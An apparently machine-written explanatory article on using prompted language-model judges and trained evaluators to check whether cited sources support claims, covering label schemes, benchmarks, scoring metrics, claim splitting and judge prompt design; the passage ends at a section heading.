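# Using language models to check whether cited evidence supports a claim: prompted judges and trained evaluators

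## What an attribution evaluator has to decide

An attribution evaluator is a system that checks whether a cited source supports a claim. The need for such systems arose with large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models write fluent answers to almost any question but sometimes get the facts wrong, so developers connected them to search and added numbered links to web pages in each answer. Bing Chat and perplexity.ai were early examples of what researchers call generative search engines. The link between a generated claim and the source offered as evidence for it is called the claim's attribution.

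A numbered link looks equally reassuring whether or not the cited page contains the fact in the sentence, so checking it requires reading the page. Before automating that check, researchers have to define what counts as support, and they have done so in several incompatible ways.

### The task

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, define the task as a function f(q, a, x), where q is the user's query, a is the generated answer and x is the reference cited for it. The function outputs one of three labels for the answer: attributable if the reference fully supports it, contradictory if it conflicts with the reference, and extrapolatory if the reference lacks the information needed to judge it.

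In one of their examples, q asks for the unemployment rate in Germany in 2020. The answer a gives 4.31%, an increase of 1.17% on 2019. The cited page x gives 3.81%, an increase of 0.67%. The place, year and quantity match but the numbers differ, so the label is contradictory. Subtracting the increases gives the same 2019 rate, 3.14%, in both versions, which suggests that the 4.31% came from another edition of the same statistics. That makes the error more forgivable but doesn't change the label, which depends only on this answer and this page.

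A second example looks similar but has a different label, extrapolatory. The query is about the highest price of a gallon of regular petrol in the United States in 2022, and the answer, citing NPR, is $6.34, in California. The NPR passage has a national average of $4.865 and a headline about ten states where the price had passed $5. These figures are compatible with a Californian price of $6.34 but don't establish it.

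The two errors take different work to detect. In the German case, an evaluator needs to find the matching figure and compare it with the one in the answer. In the petrol case, the evaluator must recognise that the passage has no matching figure, even though it covers the right subject and period and gives prices of the right size. Someone correcting the German answer can copy the right number from the page, but the petrol answer needs a better source or must be removed.

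Other researchers define the function differently, and the differences affect verdicts. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) make the query optional and join all the passages cited for a claim into one text before judging the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, leaves out the query and defines a function of one document and one claim. If there are several documents, the claim passes if any one of them supports it. A claim that needs two documents read together can therefore pass under *AttributionBench*'s definition but fail under *MiniCheck*'s.

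### What a verdict of support leaves open

An attribution evaluator has to decide whether the cited source supports a claim, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, hold that every generated statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". If a chatbot cites a page on bicycle repair for that sentence, the claim is true but unsupported. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, see an advantage in judging only support, because raters don't have to settle the facts, which is hard for all but the simplest questions, and readers can look at the source and decide how far to trust it. But even a perfect attribution evaluator would accept a false claim that accurately repeats a mistaken page, so catching bad sources requires a separate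 check.

Support is also distinct from relevance to the query. Liu and colleagues asked generative search engines whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Conventional search results for that question concern biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from such pages. Its citations were accurate, but its answer was largely irrelevant. Across the four engines in the study, those with more accurate citations were rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.96, though the exact figure deserves little weight with so few engines. Evaluators can also confuse support with relevance. When Li and colleagues included the question in the prompt, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, sometimes rejected a well-supported claim because it didn't answer the question.

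Checking whether a cited work exists is a separate task. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. The paper's own benchmark tests tools that check bibliographic records, including whether the title exists, whether the authors and venue match, and whether the identifier resolves. It excludes claim-level support because judging support requires the full text. An attribution evaluator takes up that question, with the source text already in hand. Passing one check reveals little about the other, since a paper cited under the wrong conference may fully support the sentence and a correct reference may be unrelated to it.

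### Three ways of labelling support

The oldest label scheme used here has two labels. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) introduced it as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). As Liu and colleagues restate it, the test is whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to x, a". Rashkin and colleagues first define it for standalone statements, then extend it to statements whose meaning depends on context.

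To apply AIS, Bohnet and colleagues asked human raters whether all of the information in an answer is interpretable and whether the source fully supports all of it. An answer counts as attributable only if the rater says yes to both. A sentence such as "He won it again the following year" can therefore fail before anyone looks at the source, if nothing in the context identifies "he" or "it".

Liu and colleagues apply the two-way test to a sentence and all its citations together. They also rate each citation separately as giving full, partial or no support. Partial support means that the page supports some of the information in the sentence, while the rest is missing or contradicted. Yue and colleagues instead classify the kind of error, which gives their three labels.

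The differences between the definitions are easier to see with a two-part claim, such as Liu and colleagues' example that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. The table applies each set of definitions to five pages that a chatbot might cite for this claim.

| Content of the cited page | AIS | Liu and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both benefits | Supported | Full | Attributable |
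| The cardiovascular benefit only | Unsupported | Partial | Extrapolatory |
| The cardiovascular benefit, and evidence that cholesterol does not fall | Unsupported | Partial | Contradictory |
| Evidence against both benefits | Unsupported | None | Contradictory |
| Instructions for patching a tyre | Unsupported | None | Extrapolatory |

In the second row, the three schemes label the same page unsupported, partial and extrapolatory. The lower four rows also show that the labels of one three-way scheme can't be translated into those of the other. "Partial" covers both a missing fact and a contradicted one, and "extrapolatory" covers both a page that supports half the claim and a page about tyres. Yue and colleagues admit that complex cases can blur their categories, though they consider these very rare. One example would be a claim with one part missing from the source and another part contradicted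 by it.

Both three-way schemes reduce to the two-way one if "full" and "attributable" count as supported and everything else counts as unsupported. Researchers who pool data from several projects merge the labels this way. Li and colleagues count partial support as "not attributable". *MiniCheck* does the same and drops the separate class for contradictions, on the grounds that they are rare in its data. The two-way verdict suits a filter that has to pass or stop a sentence. It leaves out what an editor would most like to know, because a sentence with one wrong detail out of five gets the same label as one with an irrelevant link.

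### Why researchers wanted a machine to do it

The best-known measurement of the problem is an audit that Liu and colleagues ran in February and March 2023 on four commercial engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They gave each engine 1,450 queries, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance examination, and 34 trained annotators checked the answers against the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

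The first figure is better known and easier to misread. It is a plain average over four very different products. Perplexity.ai scored 68.7%, NeevaAI 67.6%, Bing Chat 58.7% and YouChat 11.1%; without YouChat the average would be 65%. It also counts sentences with no citation as unsupported, but an attribution evaluator is never given those sentences because there is no source to check them against. Citation precision is closer to the evaluator's task, and by that measure about one citation in four did not support its sentence. The figures describe products from early 2023 and are a poor guide to today's engines, but they had the lasting effect of establishing that citations could not be taken on trust.

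Liu and colleagues paid annotators $1.00 for each response with citations, which took about four minutes to check by hand. Yue and colleagues quote this as about $1 for each example of a query, an answer and a reference. That overstates the cost of one judgement, since the dollar covered every sentence and citation in a response, along with ratings of fluency and usefulness. Even so, at $1 per response, checking one response from each of the 45 million chats Bing Chat served in its first month of public preview would have cost $45 million.

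Human labels are imperfect as well as expensive. To test consistency, three annotators read the same 250 responses, and any two of them agreed on more than 82% of each kind of judgement. Liu and colleagues regard that as high agreement, and for this kind of task it is. But researchers score an evaluator against the human verdict, known as the gold label, so where people disagree with each other, an evaluator that disagrees with one of them may not be wrong.

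### Two ways to build an evaluator

The first way is to prompt a general language model to act as judge. The developer writes an instruction, adds the claim and the source, and reads the model's verdict. Zero-shot prompting uses the instruction alone. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples with their correct labels; Yue and colleagues wrote three. Some prompts also ask for a chain of thought, which is written reasoning before the verdict. None of these variants changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A prompted judge needs no training data, and a developer can set one up in an afternoon.

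The second way is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A developer takes a model that already handles language, usually a small one, and trains it further on claims and sources with known labels until the right labels become more probable. The result is a trained evaluator. It is cheap to run, but finding enough labelled examples is hard because annotators are expensive. Developers therefore relabel data from related tasks (repurposed data) or have programs and language models write new examples (synthetic data).

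The most important related task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. If the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, these outcomes correspond to attributable, contradictory and extrapolatory. The German page contradicts the hypothesis of 4.31%, and the NPR passage is neutral towards the Californian price. The fit is close enough that Bohnet and colleagues used an NLI classifier in place of human AIS ratings, with 1 for attributable and 0 for anything else. *MiniCheck* argues that the likeness is limited, because standard NLI datasets contain little that resembles a generated sentence with several facts, each resting on a different part of a long document.

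### Three test collections

Researchers compare evaluators on collections of claims with gold labels, and three such collections supply most of the evidence about the two approaches.

| Collection | Origin of the claims | Test examples | Labels | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrEval-GenSearch | New Bing answers in 12 domains | 242 | Three-way | As it fell out |
| AttributionBench | Seven existing datasets | 3,296 | Two-way | Half, by design |
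| LLM-AggreFact | Ten existing datasets at first, now eleven | About 13,000 in the first ten | Two-way | 10% to 77%, by dataset |

Yue and colleagues built AttrEval-GenSearch from new queries, so that the test could not be in any model's training data. They sent the queries to Microsoft's New Bing, compared the first sentence that answered each question with its reference, and labelled the pair. The test set is carefully built but small. With 242 examples, an accuracy of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so small differences between two evaluators mean very little.

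Li and colleagues built AttributionBench from seven datasets with human labels, selecting examples so that supported and unsupported claims are equal in number. Four of the datasets provide 13,322 training examples and 1,610 test examples: ExpertQA, with questions from specialists in 32 fields; Stanford-GenSearch, the data from the 2023 audit; AttributedQA; and LFQA. These test examples are called in-distribution because they come from the same datasets as the training data. The other three datasets, BEGIN, HAGRID and a balanced selection from AttrEval-GenSearch, provide only test examples, 1,686 in total, which are called out-of-distribution. These matter more to a developer whose own claims will resemble none of the seven datasets.

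LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets from the *MiniCheck* project, includes claims from news and meeting summaries, search engine answers and Wikipedia articles. It leaves out datasets with deliberately inserted errors. The project has since added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, so the leaderboard's averages cover different material from the original paper's. Each dataset keeps its own proportion of unsupported claims. In the test portions, these make up 10% of one set of news summaries and 77% of REVEAL, a set of reasoning steps by language models.

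The three collections overlap. AttributionBench contains part of AttrEval-GenSearch. AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact both include ExpertQA, LFQA and the 2023 audit, which is named ClaimVerify in LLM-AggreFact, so an evaluator's results on these two collections are not independent.

### Scoring agreement with the gold labels

Researchers also score evaluators on these collections in different ways, and some scores can make a poor evaluator look good. Suppose a batch contains 100 claims, of which 90 are supported.

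| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label: supported (90) | 86 | 4 |
| Gold label: unsupported (10) | 6 | 4 |

The 86 claims in the top left are true positives (TP), with "supported" as the positive class, and the 4 in the bottom right are true negatives (TN). The 6 unsupported claims that the evaluator accepted are false acceptances, or false positives (FP). The 4 supported claims that it rejected are false rejections, or false negatives (FN).

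Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 90 out of 100. A program that accepts every claim without reading anything would also get 90, so the other scores are used largely to distinguish such a program from an evaluator that checks the evidence.

Two of them use precision and recall. For the supported class, precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, 86/92, and recall is the share of supported claims that the evaluator accepted, 86/90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Each class has its own F1, and macro-F1 is their unweighted average, so the ten unsupported claims count as much as the ninety supported ones. Micro-F1, which Yue and colleagues report as their overall score, pools all the verdicts before computing F1 and for this task equals accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the recall of the two classes. Cohen's kappa compares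 the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions. In this batch the gold labels are 90% supported and the evaluator accepts 92%, so p<sub>e</sub> = 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836.

| Score | Formula | Evaluator | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all claims | 0.900 | 0.900 |
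| F1, supported class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| F1, unsupported class | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.444 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.695 | 0.474 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.678 | 0.500 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>) | 0.390 | 0 |

F1 on the supported class ranks the one-line program slightly above the evaluator, so readers can't interpret an "F1" in a results table without knowing which class it refers to. The last three scores correctly rank the evaluator above the program, but the evaluator's scores are still modest because it missed six of the ten bad claims.

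None of these scores makes results fully comparable between collections with different proportions of unsupported claims. Suppose the same evaluator, with the same error rate on each class, is run on a batch in which half the claims are unsupported. Balanced accuracy, the score in *MiniCheck*, stays at 0.678 because it depends only on those two rates. Macro-F1, the score in AttributionBench, falls from 0.695 to 0.651. The share of the evaluator's flags that are correct changes much more. In the original batch it is 50%, or four out of eight. It would be 75% if a quarter of claims were unsupported, which is about the proportion of bad citations in the 2023 audit, and 90% in the half-and-half batch. Kim and colleagues report the same effect in tools that detect fabricated references, whose precision collapses when fabrications are as rare as they are in real papers. A balanced test like AttributionBench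 can measure how well an evaluator separates supported claims from unsupported ones, but it will overstate how often the evaluator's flags would be correct in a product where most citations are sound.

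## Preparing the claim and the evidence

Each example in the test collections is a claim already paired with the text cited for it. A real answer may run to several pages with dozens of links, and a developer has to turn it into such pairs before a model can judge them. The developer must decide which words each citation covers, whether to split or rewrite the sentence, and how much of the source to include. These choices can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

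### Finding the text that a citation covers

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for checking reports by deep research agents, which are language models that run many web searches and write up what they find. The reports are in Markdown, a plain-text format with fixed markings for links and headings, so a program can find the citations without a language model. The program removes blocks of code, where brackets have other uses, and collects citations in every common format. It then splits the text into sentences and assigns the citations to them.

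A citation at the end of a passage also counts for all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. This rule fits how language models often cite, with one link after three sentences. But models also write background sentences that aren't based on any source, and the rule attaches the link to those too. The cited page may then fully support the last sentence but fail to support the two before it.

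Next, the pipeline downloads each cited page and checks whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supports the facts in that sentence. A prompted judge does the last two checks. The researchers tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of citations that passed the factual check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence.

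Letting the agents search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, lowered the factual score from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. The scoring may account for part of it, because the pipeline checks a sentence against each page separately. A sentence that correctly combines information from two pages can fail on both, and an agent that has read more pages probably writes more such sentences.

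Academic papers pose a different problem because one sentence often cites several works for different things. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a prototype for peer reviewers that uses a language model to match each citation to the part of the sentence it is cited for. If a sentence credits one paper with an accuracy figure and another with a speed, the prototype checks each paper only against its own clause. In a test on eight manuscripts, it found the sentences with citations almost without error (F1 of 0.97) but was less reliable at matching claims to citations (86% accuracy).

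This approach needs citations to be next to the words they support, but language models often put them elsewhere. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), 58 of 225 annotated outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash had several citations, and 47 of those 58 had them all at the end. Other claims have no citation of their own because they rely on an earlier one. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, has separate categories for claims whose source appears elsewhere in the same section or in a previous one.

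Some sources can't be fetched. Mocan and colleagues obtained the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The rate was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. Most of the missing papers had no free copy online. *InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing literature surveys, counts an uncheckable reference as unsupported without running the judge. In biomedicine, that rule could fail most citations simply because their full text is unavailable. *CompareDR* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, takes a more sensible approach. Its instructions give the judge a separate label for insufficient material and warn that a failed download is not a contradiction.

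### Whether to split the sentence

Once a developer has a sentence and its source, the next decision is whether to judge the sentence whole. *MiniCheck* has an example that shows the appeal of splitting. A generated summary states that some airlines argue that factors like weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. The sentence contains four atomic facts, meaning statements with one piece of information each:

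1. Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
2. Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control.
3. Experts disagree about weather.
4. Experts disagree about labour problems.

In the source, a speaker named Trippler first says that both weather and labour are within the airlines' control, but then concedes that weather is not and maintains the claim only for labour. The third fact is therefore unsupported, and so is the sentence. An evaluator that checks the sentence as a whole can easily miss this because nearly all of it matches the source.

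After splitting, the developer has to combine the verdicts. A majority vote would pass the airline sentence by three to one, so *MiniCheck* requires every fact to pass. This rule also causes some supported sentences to be rejected. Suppose an evaluator is right about 95% of individual facts and its errors are independent. A supported sentence with four facts passes with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, so the evaluator wrongly rejects almost one in five. If one of the four facts is unsupported, the sentence passes only 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95³). Splitting is worthwhile only if the evaluator would do worse than this on whole sentences.

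Splitting a claim often doesn't help. The table gives balanced accuracy from *MiniCheck* and from *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), which tested three ways of splitting. AlignScore is an older trained evaluator, WiCE contains single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer ChatGPT responses.

| Study | Evaluator | Test data | Whole | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck* | GPT-4 | LLM-AggreFact | 75.3 | 75.6 |
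| *MiniCheck* | MiniCheck-FT5 (770M) | LLM-AggreFact | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| *MiniCheck* | AlignScore | LLM-AggreFact | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | MiniCheck (7B) | WiCE | 80.0 | 71.1 to 76.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | AlignScore | WiCE | 54.8 | 52.2 to 56.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | MiniCheck (7B) | FELM | 56.8 | 56.3 to 59.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | FELM | 65.3 | 57.9 to 67.3 |

For GPT-4, splitting raised the cost of the test from $107 to $212 and gained 0.3 points. Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A(k) be an evaluator's accuracy on a text of complexity k, with k<sub>o</sub> for the original and k<sub>d</sub> for the simpler pieces. Splitting helps when

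A(k<sub>d</sub>) × (1 − E) > A(k<sub>o</sub>) × (1 − e<sub>r</sub>),

where e<sub>r</sub> is the chance of retrieving bad evidence for the whole text, and E is the combined error from splitting it and retrieving evidence for every piece. A strong evaluator handles the original nearly as well as the pieces, so it has little to gain and still incurs the extra error. In this study each piece triggered its own search. An evaluator with a fixed source wouldn't have that retrieval noise, so the losses in the lower half of the table probably overstate the harm for attribution.

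Whether splitting helps also depends on the length of the text. When Hu and colleagues cut single sentences from Bing Chat into nine pieces, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.85. Cutting nine-sentence passages into six pieces raised it from 0.62 to 0.73. Splitting also introduces errors, such as leaving a pronoun without a referent or losing the "because" between two facts. These errors may be manageable. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, a manual check found problems in 11 of 120 split segments, mostly minor ones.

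Later studies still disagree about whether to split claims. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that unsplit multi-part claims often passed when the evidence supported only some of their parts, as in the airline example. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into sub-questions lowered performance, because some sub-questions concerned side issues and misdirected the model's reasoning.

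Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer a partial explanation. They had a language model, Qwen3-14B, judge rumours from Twitter against news articles. Judging whole claims gave a macro-F1 of 0.564. Splitting each claim into parts and repeating all the evidence after each part gave 0.587, which was not a significant gain, while pairing each part with its own evidence gave 0.627. On another dataset, splitting with repeated evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. The 0.627 is closer to an upper limit than to a result a developer could expect, because people had selected the evidence and the model received the correct label for each part. Without those labels, it scored 0.549, worse than with no splitting.

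With single sentences and a strong evaluator, then, it's usually better to judge each sentence whole. Splitting makes more sense for long passages or weak evaluators. It also shows an editor which part of a sentence failed, but only the sentences that the evaluator has already rejected need to be split for that.

### Whether to rewrite the claim

A sentence such as "She won a second in 1911" means little by itself. Decontextualization is rewriting a sentence so that it can be understood alone, usually by replacing pronouns and adding missing names. *MiniCheck* tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite the claims in seven datasets, which changed 11% to 57% of the claims in each. GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a judge stayed at 75.3 while the cost rose to $161, and MiniCheck-FT5's accuracy fell from 74.7 to 74.1. Rewriting probably didn't help because the evaluator already had the right document, and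 a model can guess who "she" is if the page is about Marie Curie.

Rewriting a claim for clarity can also add facts to check. A page that covers Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize but omits her birthplace only partly supports "Marie Curie, the Warsaw-born physicist, won a second Nobel Prize in 1911." Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DnDScore* that this works against splitting, which is meant to isolate one fact at a time. Their method gives the evaluator both the short claim and its context, and asks it to verify only the claim.

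He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, got much better results from a more thorough rewrite, which they call claim normalization. GPT-5-mini edits a sentence from an academic paper in three steps:

1. It cuts the sentence down to the part that the citation covers.
2. It makes "The study" the subject.
3. It joins the remaining propositions with "and", so the claim stays in one piece.

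The same model then uses the edited claim to pick up to ten sentences from the cited paper, and a classifier gives the verdict.

They tested 18 classifiers on 144 citations from library and information science, with three labels for accurate citations, minor errors and major errors. With claim normalization, average macro-F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for small trained models and from 0.47 to 0.56 for prompted judges. The comparison somewhat favors normalization, because it takes each classifier's best result from seven configurations with normalization but only three without, all on the same test items. Still, all 18 classifiers improved, and all did best with evidence that GPT-5-mini had found using the normalized claim.

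Most of the gain came from the evidence found by searching with the normalized claim. GPT-5-mini found 64% of the relevant sentences with normalized claims, up from 50% with the original ones. The trained models averaged 0.551 on the evidence found with normalized claims, compared with 0.439 on evidence found with the original claims and 0.550 on evidence chosen by people. Giving the trained models the normalized claim to judge added only about 0.02, and doing the same for prompted judges made no significant difference. This fits with *MiniCheck*'s result. Rewriting the claim does little for an evaluator that already has the right passage, but it can help a great deal in finding that passage in a long paper.

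The first step, rewriting the claim, can hide an author's overstatement. The model has to remove material that the citation was never meant to cover, and it can remove the overstatement too because the two can look the same. If it does, the evaluator will approve a claim that the author didn't make. It's safer to search with the normalized claim and base the verdict on the original wording, limited to the clause the citation is meant to support.

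A developer could instead leave the claim alone and add the user's question or the full response to the prompt. Li and colleagues tried both with GPT-3.5 on their seven test sets. Neither improved the average score, and some combinations lowered it. Adding the question caused the confusion with relevance described earlier, and adding the full response made the model more likely to confuse details. They therefore used only the claim and the evidence in their main experiments. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so it would be worth repeating the test with a current one before ruling out extra context.

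### How much of the source to show

The simplest choice is to give the judge the whole document. *InsightRAG*'s judge receives the complete cited paper with page markers and must name the strongest passage and its page, which makes the verdict easy for a person to check. Others shorten the source to save money. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for the topic check, and in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise reports, a small model first summarizes each page for the judge. Using a summary is risky because it can easily omit details the claim depends on, and the judge can't detect the omission.

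Retrieving a few passages is the usual compromise, but it can lower accuracy. Mocan and colleagues tested several models on 100 biomedical citations, first with passages marked by human annotators and then with the top three passages from their own search. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the test, scored 73% with the human-marked passages and 64% with the retrieved ones. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 65% with the human-marked passages, about the same as Terra with the retrieved ones. On full papers, even their best search method put an annotated passage in the top three only 69% of the time.

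Missing text usually causes false rejections, because the supporting sentence isn't there. It can also cause false acceptances. If a search returned only Trippler's opening remark, that both factors are within the airlines' control, the airline sentence would look fully supported, because the concession about weather comes immediately after the excerpt. A developer who retrieves passages should therefore include the sentences around them. Human annotators have often seen the whole page, which is another reason a model working from excerpts may disagree with them.

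### Claims that rest on several sources

*MiniCheck* keeps a claim's highest score from any single document, which gives the wrong result when the support is spread across two. In the cycling example, if page A covers only the cardiovascular benefit and page B covers only the lower cholesterol, the evaluator M returns 0 for each page. The maximum is then 0, so the claim is judged unsupported even though the two pages together support all of it.

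Splitting the sentence into separate facts fixes this case. Page A supports the cardiovascular fact and page B supports the cholesterol fact, so the sentence passes. But some claims can't be split. Suppose an answer states that Germany's unemployment rate rose by 0.67 percentage points from 2019 to 2020. Page A gives 3.14% for 2019, and page B gives 3.81% for 2020. The claim is a single fact that neither page contains, so an evaluator has to read both pages and subtract.

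| Method | Formula | Cycling | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single page | max<sub>j</sub> M(D<sub>j</sub>, c) | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Split, then best page for each fact | min<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> M(D<sub>j</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>) | Supported | Unsupported |
| Pages joined | M(D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub>, c) | Supported | Supported |

Here c is the claim, D<sub>j</sub> is a cited page, and a<sub>i</sub> is an atomic fact. The last column assumes that the evaluator gets the subtraction right.

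*MiniCheck* notes that developers can join documents but found no need to in its datasets, and it lists reasoning across documents as a limitation. Its accuracy figures therefore reveal little about claims that require such reasoning. Taking the maximum score across sources is too lenient when they conflict. If one page gives 3.81% and another gives 4.31%, either figure passes. A judge that reads both pages can detect the conflict, but its instructions must specify how to handle it.

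Scoring each citation separately instead tests whether each link is useful. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers about images, reports citation recall and citation precision, as the 2023 audit did, but gives half a point for partial support. The cycling sentence would get a recall of 1, because the two pages together support it, but a precision of 0.5, even though it needs both citations. In Onweller and colleagues' pipeline, which has no partial score, a strict judge would fail both citations. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which evaluates answers drawn from text and video, avoids penalizing such sentences by scoring each part of the sentence against the citations.

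Joining the cited pages is the best default when they fit in the model's input. *CompareDR*'s instructions let the judge combine evidence but not infer missing premises, which is a useful limit. If the German answer cited only page B, the claim should fail, even if the 2019 figure is easy to find. When the pages are too long to join, a developer can split the claim and check each fact against each page. This would handle the cycling sentence but still wrongly reject the German one.

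## Writing the prompt for a model judge

The question "Does this source support this claim?" is enough to get a verdict from any current model, and in easy cases the verdict is often right. The rest of the prompt covers borderline cases, where the verdict would otherwise depend on the model's default interpretation of "support".

### The parts of a prompt

A short prompt for the task might read:

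> Decide whether the source supports the claim. It does so only if it states or directly implies every part of the claim. Use only the source, even if you know that the claim is true. First compare each part of the claim with the source, and copy the passage that matters most. Then choose one label: *contradictory* if some part of the claim conflicts with the source, *extrapolatory* if nothing conflicts but the source lacks some part of the claim, or *supported* otherwise. If you can't decide between *supported* and another label, choose the other label. Reply with three fields in this order: reasoning, passage, verdict.

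This prompt assigns a role, defines support, bans outside knowledge, sets the order of the reasoning and the verdict, lists the labels, gives a rule for ties and specifies an output format.

The ban on outside knowledge matters most when a claim is true. A model may have learned in training that petrol in California passed $6 a gallon in 2022, and so accept the $6.34 claim even though the NPR passage gives no Californian price. The reasoning comes before the verdict because a language model chooses each word based on the ones before it, so only reasoning written first can change the verdict. The judge copies the passage so that a program can check that it appears in the source. When the judge errs in a close case, this tie rule makes the error a false rejection rather than a false acceptance.

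### A prompt from 2023 and one from 2026

Yue and colleagues wrote one of the earliest prompts for this task. They call the model an "Attribution Validator" and ask it whether a context supports a claim, which can be a plain sentence or a question followed by its answer. The model must answer "attributable", "contradictory" or "extrapolatory". They briefly explain the last two labels but never define "attributable".

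In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a much longer prompt for judging medical answers. Fourteen language models answered 222 questions using heart and diabetes guidelines, and attached word-for-word quotes to their claims. The judge, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, then decided whether the quotes were enough to establish each claim.

| Part | Yue and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
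|---|---|---|
| Role | Attribution validator | Clinical evidence auditor |
| Definition of support | None | The quote directly and explicitly supports every point |
| Outside knowledge | No rule | Forbidden |
| Labels | Attributable, contradictory, extrapolatory | Fully supported, partially supported, not supported, contradicted |
| Order | No rule | Reasoning, copied passage, verdict |
| Output | Free text, from which a program extracts the label | Fixed fields |
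| Ties | No rule | The label that gives the claim less credit, for true toss-ups only |

One claim in the study shows why the longer definition is useful. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote gives the dose and the purpose but not when to start, so the verdict is "partially supported". A model that knows the usual medical advice could easily overlook the missing start time.

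The four labels also separate cases that the older schemes merge. A page that confirms only one of cycling's two benefits is "partially supported", a page about tyres is "not supported", and a page that confirms one benefit but denies the other is "contradicted", because a contradiction overrides the other labels. When the quote doesn't fully support a claim, the judge must also record whether the claim adds a point missing from the quote or overstates one in it, for example by turning "may consider" into "should".

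The judge also sees the user's question. In tests by Li and colleagues, the question led GPT-3.5 to confuse support with relevance, even though the prompt told it not to judge by the question. The clinical prompt is more specific. It tells the judge not to fault a claim for relying on details from the question, such as the patient's age, but never to count the question as evidence. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether this wording solves the problem.

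Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.858 and 0.810 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.853 between the two annotators, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge disagreed with one annotator six times and with the other eight times, and each time it chose the less favourable label. The tie rule pushes the judge in that direction, but nobody ran the prompt without it to measure its effect. Neither annotator found a false acceptance among the 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported, though with so few cases the true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 10%.

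This task was easier than most because the evidence consisted of short quotes instead of whole pages, and contradictions were rare. Across all fourteen models, the judge labelled only 2 of 7,049 claims as contradicted, so the comparison is almost no test of how well this prompt would catch a wrong number like the one in the German example.

Models given the same detailed prompt can still differ in how strictly they judge. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 the same instructions as the DeepSeek judge, and the two models' agreement with it, measured by kappa, was 0.788 and 0.647 respectively. On claims written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, the DeepSeek judge rated 74% as fully supported, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini and 54% for Grok. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also found that current judges with similar F1 scores had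 quite different rates of false acceptance and false rejection. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the prompt again.

### How much the wording matters

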